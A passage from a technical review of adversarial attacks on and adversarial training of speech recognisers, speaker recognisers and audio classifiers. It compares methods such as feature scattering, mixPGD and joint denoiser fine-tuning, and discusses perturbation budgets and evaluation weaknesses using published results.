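The entries of T are non-negative, and each row and column adds up to 1/n. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds an approximate solution by rescaling the rows and columns in turn.

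Suppose an attack on two recordings moves each one's output close to the other's clean output. Matching each perturbed recording with its own original gives distances of 0.6 and 0.5, an average of 0.55. Matching them crosswise gives 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.25. D is the smaller average, so making two recordings look like each other raises it only a little. To raise it further, the attack has to move the batch somewhere new, hence the name "scattering". The attack must start from a random point because D is at its minimum of zero on the clean inputs, where there is no gradient to follow.

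On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Wang's feature-scattering classifier was 70.5% accurate under PGD-20, compared with 44.9% for ordinary PGD training. Accuracy fell to 57.5% when they matched each image only with its own perturbed copy, so matching across the batch contributed a lot. In 100-step attacks, replacing PGD's cross-entropy loss with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which compares the correct class's score with that of the highest-scoring wrong class, reduced the classifier's accuracy from 68.6% to 60.6%. The PGD-trained classifier stayed at about 45% under both losses. Some of feature scattering's lead therefore arose because cross-entropy PGD was a weak attack against it.

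The weakness of feature scattering is much more obvious on speech. Monisankha Pal and colleagues compared it with PGD training in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, using ten attack steps in training and an ε of 0.002 on the waveform. Feature scattering gave 53.19% accuracy under 40 steps of ordinary PGD and 32.54% under 40 steps with the margin loss, while PGD training gave 75.55% and 75.34%. Feature scattering raises the loss without aiming at any particular error, so the model is trained on few examples like those produced by an attack that does.

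Pal and colleagues proposed a hybrid method whose inner step maximises an equally weighted sum of cross-entropy, feature scattering and margin losses. It raised the two accuracies to 78.84% and 78.52%, and accuracy on clean speech was 97.68%, compared with 97.30% for PGD training. Feature scattering was the least effective of the single losses they tried, but adding it to cross-entropy gave the best result of any pair under ten-step PGD.

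### mixPGD on LibriSpeech

Huq and colleagues use the same pair in mixPGD, with CTC taking the place of cross-entropy:

L = L_CTC + β · L_OT

L_OT is the optimal-transport distance between the clean and perturbed outputs, and β is 1. The weight update then lowers only the CTC loss. Pal and colleagues had combined supervised and unsupervised attacks for speaker recognition in 2020, although Huq and colleagues claim to be the first to consider the combination.

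The data came from LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobook readings. The recogniser has convolutional layers with shortcut connections, followed by recurrent layers that process the sequence in both directions and fully connected layers that output character probabilities for each time step. Even without an attack, it got more than one word in four wrong. Huq and colleagues trained five versions and tested them with an ε of 0.00004 against FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, an iterated FGSM that accumulates the gradient over its steps. The table gives the WER in percent under white-box attacks.

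| Attack | Standard training | FGSM training | PGD training | Feature scattering | mixPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.78 | 33.70 | 33.16 | 30.01 | 29.02 |
| FGSM | 48.70 | 40.23 | 39.20 | 39.08 | 35.07 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.29 | 39.75 | 39.54 | 41.02 | 35.15 |
| PGD-20 | 69.69 | 40.29 | 39.59 | 45.34 | 35.29 |
| PGD-100 | 75.61 | 40.45 | 41.02 | 47.60 | 35.39 |
| Increase from none to PGD-20 | 40.91 | 6.59 | 6.43 | 15.33 | 6.27 |

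All four kinds of adversarial training helped a great deal. PGD-20 raised the standard model's WER by 41 points, but raised it by only about 6 points for three of the adversarially trained models. Feature scattering again did well against one-step attacks but got worse as the number of steps grew.

In the transfer test, Huq and colleagues computed perturbations on a different recogniser. With 50 steps of PGD, the WER was 46.43% for standard training, 34.05% for FGSM training, 33.32% for PGD training and 29.38% for mixPGD. The last three are within 0.4 points of the same models' WER on clean speech, so the transferred perturbations barely affected those models.

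### Where mixPGD's lead comes from

mixPGD has the lowest WER in every attacked row, and Huq and colleagues present this as better robustness. Under PGD-20 it leads PGD training by 4.30 points (their text says 4.1). With no attack at all, it already leads by 4.14 points. The attack itself adds 6.43 points to the WER of the PGD-trained model and 6.27 to that of mixPGD, a difference of 0.16. Measured as a proportion of the clean WER, mixPGD actually suffers slightly more, with an increase of 22% against 19%. In the transfer test the lead is 3.94 points, again about the same as on clean speech.

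The exception is PGD-100, where the lead grows to 5.63 points, though this growth is probably not a real effect. Between PGD-20 and PGD-100, the PGD-trained model's word error rate rises by 1.43 points, while its character error rate barely changes, from 12.860% to 12.863%. PGD-100 adds 2.22 points to the character error rate for PGD training and 2.15 for mixPGD.

Training with mixPGD mostly produced a better recogniser, which stayed better under attack. That is still useful, since users care about how many words the recogniser gets wrong. Pal and colleagues' hybrid, by contrast, helped mainly under attack, leading PGD training by only 0.38 points on clean speech but by 3.29 under PGD-40.

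It is also unclear how much the optimal-transport term contributes to the better clean WER. When Huq and colleagues replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, the WER under PGD-20 was 40.13%, no better than with plain PGD training. They see this as a reason to prefer optimal transport, and they may be right, but they do not report the clean WER of that version or repeat any training run with a different random seed. A few points of difference between single runs of a weak recogniser could have other causes.

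The description of the method also leaves it unclear whether recordings are matched across a batch. The printed algorithm perturbs one recording at a time. If the program compares each recording only with its own perturbed copy, there is nothing to match across the batch, and L_OT is just a cosine distance. In Zhang and Wang's experiments on images, that change lowered accuracy by 13 points. The balance between the two terms is also uncertain, because a cosine distance cannot exceed 2, while the CTC loss of a whole sentence can be far larger unless the program divides it by the length of the transcript. PyTorch, the library in Nguyen's tutorial, does this by default.

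The printed mixPGD algorithm also doesn't keep perturbations within the limit ε. It starts from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, two and a half times ε, so about 69% of the entries begin outside the permitted range. The update formula doesn't clip them back into that range, and it takes steps of size ε, although the text gives the step size as ε/4. Huq and colleagues do not state how many steps they used in training. Their code may well include the clipping. If it doesn't, the mixPGD model was trained on larger perturbations than those used in the test, and comparing it with a properly clipped PGD baseline would be unfair.

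In 24 of the table's 25 combinations of model and attack, the WER is between 3.0 and 3.4 times the character error rate. For the standard model on clean speech, the ratio is only 2.5, because that model has the lowest WER of the five but the highest character error rate, 11.34%. One of these two figures may be wrong, which would change how much adversarial training appears to worsen recognition of clean speech.

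It is also unclear whether the ε of 0.00004 applies to the waveform or to the Mel spectrogram. Huq and colleagues call x the audio input, which suggests the waveform, but they also say that they trained and tested on Mel spectrograms, and the network in Nguyen's code takes those as input. On the waveform, 0.00004 is 1.3 steps of the 16-bit scale, or an SNR of about 68 dB for speech with an RMS of 0.1. On Mel values, it has no fixed loudness. Nguyen's code uses band powers without a logarithm, so the same ε could be negligible in a loud band and larger than the entire content of a nearly silent one. Huq and colleagues cite Jati and colleagues for a similarly small perturbation, but those experiments used an ε of 0.0005 to 0.005 on the waveform, 12 to 125 times larger.

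FGSM and PGD training may have given almost equal results because the budget was so small that the loss was close to linear within it. The FGSM-trained model fits this explanation well, but the standard model, whose WER was 48.70% under FGSM and 75.61% under PGD-100, does not. The budget was small enough for one-step training to make the loss close to linear within it, but it was not so before training.

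With Pal and colleagues' larger budget, one-step training no longer managed this, and PGD-trained models were far more robust. Speaker recognition is easier than transcription, so the numbers would not apply directly to speech recognisers, but training a speech recogniser at a similar budget would be a much better test of whether the extra steps are worthwhile.

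## How much robustness remains against larger perturbations and stronger attacks

Perturbation budgets in speech recognition studies differ by a factor of 5,000. Huq and colleagues trained and tested mixPGD with an ε of 0.00004. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) attacked their recognisers with ε values up to 0.2.

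### The budgets in decibels

The table below converts each budget to an SNR for speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05, assuming that the perturbation changes every sample by the full ε. At the RMS of 0.1 assumed earlier, every SNR would be 6 dB higher. The lower RMS suits LibriSpeech, which many of these studies use. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave most LibriSpeech utterances an SNR of 10 to 14 dB, which implies an RMS between 0.03 and 0.05. The sentence reporting these SNRs gives the standard deviation as 0.1, but the results are for 0.01. The table also includes *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), an attack study with a limit of 20 dB.

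| ε | SNR | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 62 dB | Huq and colleagues, training and tests |
| 0.0001 | 54 dB | Joshi and colleagues and Żelasko and colleagues, weakest tests |
| 0.0005 | 40 dB | Jati and colleagues, smallest budget |
| 0.001 | 34 dB | Joshi and colleagues and Żelasko and colleagues, tests |
| 0.002 | 28 dB | Pal and colleagues, training and tests |
| 0.0022 | 27 dB | Nafez and colleagues, tests |
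| 0.004 | 22 dB | Nafez and colleagues, training |
| 0.005 | 20 dB | *Hearing the Unspoken*, tests; Jati and colleagues, largest budget |
| 0.01 | 14 dB | Joshi and colleagues and Żelasko and colleagues, tests |
| 0.02 | 8 dB | Joshi and colleagues, largest budget in training |
| 0.1 | −6 dB | Joshi and colleagues and Żelasko and colleagues, tests |
| 0.2 | −12 dB | Joshi and colleagues and Żelasko and colleagues, strongest tests |

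If the smallest budget applies to the waveform at all, it is about 1.3 steps of 16-bit audio, and an attacker who saved the perturbed audio as a 16-bit file would have to round the perturbation to a single step.

*Sequential Randomized Smoothing* considers noise hard to hear above 20 to 25 dB, a more lenient threshold than the 30 to 40 dB that Olivier and Raj later estimated for imperceptible noise. Budgets from 34 dB upwards are therefore probably inaudible in most recordings, those between 20 and 28 dB may leave a faint hiss, and anyone would hear a perturbation at 14 dB. At an ε of 0.1 the perturbation has four times the energy of the speech, and at 0.2 it has sixteen times, so failures at those levels are weak evidence about hidden attacks. Joshi and colleagues point out that ordinary Gaussian noise of that strength would also do serious damage.

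Targeted attacks can succeed well below that level. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended DeepSpeech 2 and made the model output the target sentence perfectly at an SNR of 27 dB. The paper attributes SNRs of 30 to 40 dB to Carlini and Wagner's original experiments, but the decibel figure they published is not an SNR.

### Six versions of one recogniser

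Joshi and colleagues started from a strong hybrid recogniser (the frame-by-frame type that Sun and colleagues used) with a WER of about 4.5% on clean speech. Its network is a Conformer, which combines attention with convolution. They compared this undefended system with five defended ones:

- Randomized smoothing adds faint Gaussian noise (σ = 0.001) to the input to mask the perturbation.
- A denoiser, a convolutional network that works on the waveform, tries to remove the perturbation before recognition. It learned from a stored collection of attacked recordings, each paired with the clean original.
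- Adversarial fine-tuning of the recogniser starts from the trained model and continues with seven-step PGD examples. The researchers chose this over adversarial training from scratch because the latter has trouble converging on speech.
- Joint adversarial fine-tuning places the denoiser in front of the recogniser, attacks the pair as a single network and updates both.
- A variant of the joint method updates only the denoiser and freezes the recogniser.

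The last four systems also add the Gaussian noise, so randomized smoothing is a fairer baseline for them than the undefended system. For training, the program drew ε from a log-uniform distribution between 0.0001 and 0.02, so about 44% of the draws were below 0.001 and only 13% were above 0.01.

All test attacks were white-box, and their gradients passed through both the denoiser and the recogniser. Each attack targeted a false transcript about as long as the original, and PGD used a step size of ε/5. The table gives WER (%) against the true transcript as FGSM/PGD-7.

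| System | ε = 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.4 / 6.4 | 7.2 / 25.9 | 11.6 / 63.6 | 74.8 / 95.7 | 91.3 / 97.9 |
| Randomized smoothing | 4.9 / 4.8 | 10.4 / 10.5 | 13.1 / 65.7 | 79.2 / 94.7 | 94.5 / 97.2 |
| Denoiser | 5.0 / 5.0 | 6.0 / 5.9 | 21.7 / 40.6 | 81.7 / 92.6 | 98.8 / 95.8 |
| Fine-tuned recogniser | 4.9 / 4.9 | 5.7 / 5.9 | 20.5 / 40.4 | 82.3 / 93.7 | 99.3 / 96.1 |
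| Joint, both updated | 5.1 / 5.3 | 5.7 / 5.2 | 6.0 / 12.2 | 21.4 / 79.0 | 55.6 / 92.7 |
| Joint, only denoiser updated | 6.1 / 6.2 | 6.2 / 6.4 | 9.7 / 10.3 | 90.1 / 65.3 | 100.0 / 89.8 |

The test used only the first 100 utterances of LibriSpeech's clean test set because the attacks take so long to compute. Judging by the spacing of the reported figures, these utterances contain about 2,050 words, so a single error shifts the WER by 0.05 points. The random noise also adds some variation, and the clean WER of the same system differs by up to 0.3 points between two sets of results. Small gaps in the table are therefore not meaningful, but most of the gaps at an ε of 0.01 are far larger than this variation.

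At a perturbation size of 0.001, random noise alone lowers the WER under PGD-7 from 25.9% to 10.5%, and fine-tuning the recogniser lowers it further to 5.9%. At 0.01, the noise no longer helps, and the fine-tuned recogniser has a WER of 40.4%, compared with 12.2% and 10.3% for the joint systems.

Oddly, fine-tuning the recogniser makes FGSM more damaging at 0.01, raising WER from 11.6% to 20.5%. A likely explanation is that FGSM is a poor attack on the undefended system, because the gradient is a poor guide to the loss so far from the clean input. PGD-7 causes over five times as many errors as FGSM on the undefended system at 0.01. Adversarial training tends to make the loss smoother, which makes a single large step more likely to succeed.

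In the bottom row at 0.1, however, FGSM does more harm than PGD-7. FGSM always changes every sample by the full ε, while PGD can end with smaller changes. With noise louder than the speech, volume probably matters more than a well-chosen direction.

### More attack steps

Joshi and colleagues then ran PGD with 500 steps. This table gives the WER in percent against both the true transcript and the attacker's phrase. A successful defence keeps the first low and the second high.

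| System | ε = 0.01: true transcript | ε = 0.01: attacker's phrase | ε = 0.1: true transcript | ε = 0.1: attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.81 | 40.71 | 100.59 | 16.47 |
| Randomized smoothing | 101.41 | 16.37 | 101.22 | 17.19 |
| Denoiser | 94.05 | 55.40 | 92.44 | 71.96 |
| Fine-tuned recogniser | 68.84 | 91.07 | 101.95 | 10.03 |
| Joint, both updated | 62.36 | 97.94 | 96.25 | 48.92 |
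| Joint, only denoiser updated | 25.40 | 100.05 | 82.84 | 93.23 |

At 0.01, the two joint systems have similar WERs under PGD-7, 12.2% for the one with both networks updated and 10.3% for the other. With 500 steps, these rise to 62.4% and 25.4%. The denoiser and the fine-tuned recogniser, whose scores were almost identical in every column of the earlier table, now differ by 25 points. An evaluation with only seven steps, the number used in training, would have missed these changes.

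No system produces a useful transcript at 0.1, five times the largest budget in training. The fine-tuned recogniser even gives the attacker the best result in the table, reproducing the false phrase with a WER of 10%. Joshi and colleagues report that the best joint system reduces the WER by 45.08 points on average under PGD-500, but this combines a reduction of 72.4 points at 0.01 with one of 17.8 points at 0.1. (For PGD-7, their abstract gives a mean "increase" of 22.3 points where the results show a decrease.)

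Even 500 steps may not find the worst perturbation. Against the undefended system at 0.01, the attack reaches a WER of 40.7% on its chosen phrase, but it does better, at 16.4%, against the same recogniser with added noise. Random noise should not make the attack easier, so the search on the undefended system probably got stuck and the noise helped it progress. Steps of ε/5 are also coarse for the final adjustments, so a better attack could well raise the 25.4% of the best system.

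A short attack can greatly overstate a model's robustness. Żelasko and colleagues trained an undefended Transformer recogniser with and without label smoothing, which gives a little of the target probability to wrong symbols. At an ε of 0.01, label smoothing lowered the WER under PGD-7 from 58.6% to 22.6%, but PGD-7 had mostly missed harmful perturbations of the smoothed model. Smoothing raised the WER under single-step FGSM from 22.2% to 65.3%, and a stronger targeted attack forced its phrase about equally well on both versions, with a target WER of 4.0% with smoothing and 5.8% without.

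Extra steps matter much less for very small budgets. In the mixPGD experiments, at about 62 dB, going from 20 to 100 steps barely changed the results of the PGD-trained model. Extra steps also matter less when the attacker computes the perturbation on another model. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned public recognisers to resist perturbations computed on the original models, then attacked them with such perturbations. On their Whisper model, 1,000 steps of PGD gave a WER of 22.5% for Polish and 25.3% for Portuguese, compared with 24.2% and 21.7% for their own 50-step attack with momentum. The extra steps refine the perturbation for the public model, and these refinements may not carry over to the fine-tuned one. Small random changes to the audio at each step, such as shifts and filtering, strengthened the attack more reliably, adding 1.4 to 3.2 points across three models and two languages.

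### Why the joint system gained more

The denoiser is not robust by itself. An attacker who differentiates through it raises the WER to 94% at ε = 0.01, so most of the joint system's robustness must come from adversarial fine-tuning. But fine-tuning improved robustness far more with the denoiser in place than on the recogniser alone.

The denoiser had already been trained on stronger attacks than the recogniser trained alone. Its stored examples came from PGD with 10 to 200 steps and L-infinity budgets (ε) of up to 0.1, deliberately weighted towards stronger attacks. The recogniser trained alone saw only seven-step attacks with an ε of at most 0.02. Storing the examples made the longer attacks practical, because each had to be computed only once instead of at every update.

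The denoiser also had a training signal that was easier to learn from. Its original training compared its output with the clean recording at several time and frequency resolutions, which directly indicated what to remove. A recogniser learns only from the loss on the transcript and must also keep recognising ordinary speech. Joshi and colleagues expected the smaller denoiser to need fewer epochs, and froze the recogniser because they feared it would overfit to the attacked examples. When they updated both networks, robustness dropped sharply between 7 and 500 attack steps, which is consistent with such overfitting.

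However, they did not fine-tune the recogniser alone on the stored attacks, so we cannot tell how much of the advantage comes from the additional network and how much from its training data. The result is good evidence that the combination works, but weak evidence that a recogniser needs a denoiser to learn the same robustness.

Randomized smoothing is also not tested entirely fairly here. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* used noise 10 to 20 times stronger, fine-tuned the recogniser to handle it, and combined 16 noisy transcripts by voting on each word. A 50-step PGD attack drove undefended DeepSpeech 2 to a WER of 100% at 25 dB, but reached 100% against the proposed defences only at 10 to 15 dB.

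### Forcing a phrase and ruining a transcript

At an ε of 0.01, PGD-500 almost completely fails to make the fine-tuned recogniser output the attacker's phrase (target WER 91%), but the recogniser still gets more than two thirds of the spoken words wrong. Without any defence, the recogniser already got 63.6% of the words wrong under PGD-7 at the same ε, although the target WER stayed above 90%.

An attacker who wants to force a specific phrase has to make that exact word sequence more probable than all its competitors. A denial-of-service attack, which aims only to ruin the transcript, just needs some wrong word to become more probable than the right one at each point, and there are many wrong words to choose from. A perturbation that gets halfway to forcing the attacker's phrase has therefore usually ruined the transcript already.

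Joshi and colleagues illustrate the two scores with a speaker who says "This is the human ASR output". The attacker wants the transcript "Transfer $1000 from my account", but the attack produces "Transfer a sand from my account". This has one substitution and one insertion relative to the attacker's five-word phrase, a target WER of 40%, and every word is wrong relative to what the speaker said.

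The vocoder defence of Żelasko and colleagues shows the same gap. When the attacker did not know about the vocoder, DeepSpeech 2 had a WER of 37.2% against the true transcript and 102.4% against the attacker's phrase. When the attack included the vocoder, these became 97.6% and 93.0%. The defence still blocked the attacker's phrase, but the transcript was almost entirely wrong. This may be acceptable for a voice assistant that can make payments, but it makes a transcription service useless.

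*Hear No Evil* reports that robustness followed similar trends under both measures in its experiments, so the target WER is of some use as a guide, but it can't replace the WER against the true transcript. Joshi and colleagues' figures for the latter probably overstate robustness, because their test attacks aimed to produce a false phrase and caused other errors only as a side effect. An untargeted PGD-500 attack would probably do more damage at the same ε.

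### Attacks outside the norm budget

People notice some perturbations more easily than others of the same norm, partly because a loud sound masks quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Psychoacoustic attacks shape the perturbation to stay below this masking threshold. According to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing*, they need as much noise as attacks without this shaping, but the noise is harder to notice. Adversarial training with a large ε would in principle cover these perturbations, since the inner maximisation searches over them. An ε chosen to keep flat hiss inaudible may be too small, because a shaped perturbation can be larger and still go unnoticed. Żelasko and colleagues tested a psychoacoustic attack only against defences other than adversarial training, and Joshi and colleagues did not include one.

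In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the perturbed recording and a microphone picks it up. Playback, the room and recording all alter the signal, so the ε of the original file no longer describes what reaches the recogniser. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack indoors with 100 English utterances from three speakers. The recogniser's WER was 7.45% on smartphone recordings of the unattacked audio and 78.23% on recordings of the attacked audio. *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, their paper, does not say that the recogniser was adversarially trained, so the experiment shows that the attack survives playback but not that it defeats adversarial training.

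Their main experiment does test adversarially trained models, using resynthesised speech. The attack slightly changes an internal representation of the speech, from which a vocoder rebuilds the audio, rather than adding noise to the waveform. A waveform norm is almost meaningless here because the rebuilt waveform can differ greatly from the original and still sound the same. For example, delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by eight samples at the usual sampling rate doesn't change how it sounds, but the difference from the original has twice the tone's amplitude, an SNR of −6 dB.

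Liao and colleagues computed all attacks on the public Whisper-small and applied them to four adversarially trained versions. Ordinary PGD perturbations raised the WER of these versions on LibriSpeech to 8–10%, up from just under 6% on clean speech. An iterated form of FGSM designed to transfer better raised the WER to 30–39%. Resynthesised speech raised it to 67–71%, only slightly below the undefended model's 75%. On Mandarin, the four versions also got about two thirds of the characters wrong.

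The vocoder alone does not explain these errors. Without the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser, the WER of the rebuilt speech was only 6.6%. The attacked recordings were also intelligible to people. Ten volunteers transcribed them with a WER of 5.47% and judged 86% of them indistinguishable from the originals.

The low figures for PGD should not count as evidence of white-box robustness, because the attacker never used the defended models' gradients. An attacker with those gradients could presumably do better with resynthesised speech too, which makes the already high figures there more worrying. Żelasko and colleagues had decided against adversarial training partly because it can fail on kinds of attack absent from training, as it did here. Training on resynthesised examples might close this gap, but Liao and colleagues leave such defences to future work.

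## Adversarial training of keyword spotters and sound classifiers

A keyword spotter or sound classifier gives one label to a whole clip, so an attack on it either succeeds or fails. Unlike a speech recognizer, it produces no partly wrong transcript to score and has no decoder between the loss and the output.

### One boundary per clip

A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the highest. Let m be the correct class's score minus the score of its closest rival. The label changes where m = 0, which is the decision boundary. If the scores are roughly linear around a clip, the smallest L-infinity budget that reaches the boundary is

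ε = m / ‖∇m‖₁

For a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, with a lead of m = 2 and a mean absolute gradient of 0.05, the estimated distance to the decision boundary is m / ‖∇m‖₁ = 2 / (16,000 × 0.05) = 0.0025. To increase this distance, adversarial training has to widen the lead or shrink the gradient. The DeepFool attack uses the L2 version, m / ‖∇m‖₂, and repeats the calculation from each new point until the label changes. A transcribed sentence has no such single distance, because every wrong transcript has its own boundary and crossing it may change one word or all of them.

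The problem now has the same form as image classification, so researchers can run attack software written for images. Foolbox is a Python package with many standard attacks. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that counts a clip as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. The clips are short, usually one to five seconds, so computing each gradient takes little compute.

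### Perturbing the spectrogram instead of the sound

Many sound classifiers take spectrograms as image inputs, and many studies attack them by perturbing the spectrogram instead of the waveform. In *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) justify this by the lack of reliable attacks on raw audio and by its size (five seconds can take 110,250 numbers). Neither reason is very convincing, because Carlini and Wagner had already attacked waveforms in 2018, and the spectrograms that Esmaeilpour and Cardinal used in a later study contain 1.2 million numbers (1,568 by 768).

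A more serious problem, already present in Sun and colleagues' experiments, is that a perturbed spectrogram may not correspond to any sound. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, therefore projected each perturbed spectrogram back onto those that an actual signal can produce. The usual spectrogram also leaves out phase, the timing of each frequency's wave within the frame, so different waveforms can have the same spectrogram. Flipping the sign of every sample, for example, changes the waveform but not the spectrogram. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022) describes spectrogram and waveform as convertible in both directions without ambiguity, which cannot be right for spectrograms without phase.

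An attacker who has the original recording can take the missing phase from it. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) attacked spectrograms of music in ten genres and rebuilt the audio with the original phase, at an SNR of about 20 dB. FGSM lowered the spectrogram classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 16.8%. The rebuilt audio lowered the accuracy of a separate waveform classifier to 27.9%, compared with 78.3% on clips rebuilt without an attack. The basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in steps, lowered the spectrogram classifier's accuracy further, to 9.9%, but the waveform classifier's only to 33.4%. The procedure failed with mel spectrograms because even unattacked ones produced very noisy audio.

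Robustness on spectrograms can differ from robustness on audio. Training on spectrogram perturbations makes a model resist some changes that no loudspeaker could produce. But faint noise in the waveform can also change a log spectrogram by far more than the training limit, ε. Suppose one frequency band is 60 dB quieter than the loud bands, and a perturbation adds noise to it at 40 dB below the loud bands. The quiet band then has about 101 times its former energy, and the natural logarithm of its energy rises by 4.6. By comparison, Sun and colleagues trained their speech recogniser with an ε of 0.3 on log spectrogram features.

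### Environmental sounds

Kereliuk and colleagues also made an early attempt at adversarial training on audio. They used their attack to train new music classifiers and found that these were no more resistant to it. Five years later, *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, by Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal, reported some protection, but with serious drawbacks.

The study used two public datasets. UrbanSound8K has 8,732 clips of up to four seconds in ten classes, such as drilling and sirens, and ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes. The researchers made both datasets four times larger by shifting the pitch of the clips. They compared Fourier spectrograms with wavelet spectrograms, which represent the signal using short wave-shaped functions at different scales. They tested each kind with and without tonnetz features, which describe harmony. They fine-tuned six networks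 designed for images, from AlexNet to ResNet-56, on each of the four representations.

Training used only FGSM examples, but the tests used six other attacks:

- BIM-a, which stops at the first perturbation that changes the label
- BIM-b, which continues for a fixed number of steps
- the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes a few selected points
- DeepFool
- Carlini and Wagner's attack
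- a black-box attack that estimates gradients by querying the model

Before adversarial training, the researchers set each attack's budget high enough to reach a fooling rate above 90%. They then attacked the adversarially trained models twice, first with the L2 norm of the perturbation limited to 3 and then without this limit. The table shows the results averaged over the six networks.

| Data and representation | Clean accuracy before (%) | Reported drop after (%) | Fooling rate after, L2 ≤ 3 (%) | Increase in perturbation needed |
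|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, Fourier | 67.5 | 10.3 | 52.6 | 1.92× |
| ESC-50, wavelet | 68.9 | 13.6 | 53.0 | 1.85× |
| ESC-50, Fourier and tonnetz | 68.2 | 23.3 | 53.7 | 1.94× |
| ESC-50, wavelet and tonnetz | 68.8 | 20.1 | 52.6 | 2.15× |
| UrbanSound8K, Fourier | 88.0 | 15.6 | 55.2 | 1.83× |
| UrbanSound8K, wavelet | 89.1 | 17.0 | 54.7 | 2.26× |
| UrbanSound8K, Fourier and tonnetz | 88.4 | 22.3 | 52.8 | 2.01× |
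| UrbanSound8K, wavelet and tonnetz | 89.4 | 24.1 | 55.5 | 2.00× |

Without the limit, the attacks again fooled every model more than 90% of the time. They needed perturbations about twice as large on average, a difference of 6 dB. The fooling rate is the area under a curve of attack success, so subtracting it from 100 does not give robust accuracy.

Adversarial training severely reduced clean accuracy. The most accurate model, a ResNet-56 with wavelet and tonnetz features, scored 91.36% on UrbanSound8K before adversarial training, and the reported drop is 26.08%. That leaves about 65% if the drop is in percentage points, or 68% if it is relative to the original accuracy. Adding tonnetz features hardly changed the original accuracy, but it made the drop 6 to 13 points larger without consistently improving robustness.

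Part of this drawback may come from the training loss. Sallo and colleagues start from a weighted sum of the losses on clean and perturbed examples, but then set the total equal to the loss on perturbed examples alone. Taken literally, this formula removes clean spectrograms from training, although they also describe adding adversarial examples to the original data.

Which network is most robust also depends on the measure. AlexNet had the lowest fooling rate under the limit in all eight comparisons, but attacks on ResNet-56 needed the largest relative increase in perturbation in four of them. AlexNet also had the lowest clean accuracy in seven of the eight, which fits the inverse relation between accuracy and robustness that Esmaeilpour and colleagues reported in 2022 for models without adversarial training.

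### Better clean accuracy without much robustness

Bird recordings gave the opposite result on clean accuracy. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained models on recordings that mostly feature one bird at close range and tested them on recordings from stationary microphones, with background noise and overlapping species. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a two-part loss:

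L(θ, x, y) + β · D(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term rewards correct labels on clean audio. The second penalises any difference D between the model's outputs for the clean and perturbed inputs, and β sets the balance. The researchers also perturbed the network's weights during training, which tends to improve robustness on new data. They computed δ with a single FGSM step on standardised log-Mel spectrograms, using an ε of 0.1.

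Their accuracy measure was mean average precision, which is 1 when the model ranks every clip containing a species above every clip without it. Averaged over seven test sets, it rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a network that compares each clip with learned examples. The gains tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training recordings, but the evidence for this is weak, since the rank correlation was 0.43 over seven datasets. The baseline lacked weight perturbations as well as adversarial training, so the perturbations may account for some of the improvement.

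Adversarial training gave the models little protection against attacks on their predicted labels. Under ten-step PGD with an ε of 0.01, the better model kept about 15% of its clean performance. At 0.05, half the ε used in training, every model kept less than 1%. The models were better at resisting an attack that only pushes the network's internal features away from their clean values. At 0.05, the better model kept 56% of its performance under this attack, compared with 2% after ordinary training.

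Single-step training can therefore be useful augmentation even when it fails as a defence. It probably helped here because the test recordings differed so much from the training recordings. Sallo and colleagues tested on a held-out 30% of the datasets they trained on, so there was less of a difference for adversarial training to overcome.

### Robust keyword spotting with a small model

The FGSM studies of keyword spotters mainly aimed to reduce missed keywords and false alarms. *VIC-KD* (Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) instead tested deliberate attacks, on models small enough for a cheap device. The models were trained by knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a much larger "teacher". The teachers, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, each had 94.4 million parameters, while the students, XVector and TC-ResNet, had 80,400 and 67,700.

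Ordinary distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. VIC-KD instead compares internal representations. The teacher processes one altered version of a recording, and the student processes another with an adversarial perturbation added. The alterations include noise, echo, changes of speed and missing pieces. Writing Z for the teacher's representations of a batch and Z′ for the student's, the distillation loss is

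Inv(Z, Z′) + Var(Z′) + Cov(Z′)

The invariance term, Inv, is the mean squared difference between the two sets of representations, so it pulls the student's response to attacked audio towards the teacher's response to unattacked audio. The variance term, Var, keeps the student from giving every recording the same representation. The covariance term, Cov, discourages different parts of the representation from carrying the same information, which matters in a network with so little capacity. The full training loss is a weighted average of this sum and the TRADES loss.

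The data came from Speech Commands, which has about 100,000 one-second recordings of 35 words. In the main experiment, the models chose between 12 classes: ten commands, "unknown" and silence. The L-infinity budget ε was 0.0015. If it applies to the waveform, this gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB for speech with an RMS of 0.05. Training used ten PGD steps of ε/5, the same setting as for Jati and colleagues' speaker recogniser.

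Guimarães and colleagues tested the models with three AutoAttack methods: a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, a targeted version of that attack, and FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They do not list the standard suite's fourth attack, a gradient-free search that can expose models whose gradients mislead the other attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent. Where a model has a teacher, the teacher is an ordinarily trained WavLM.

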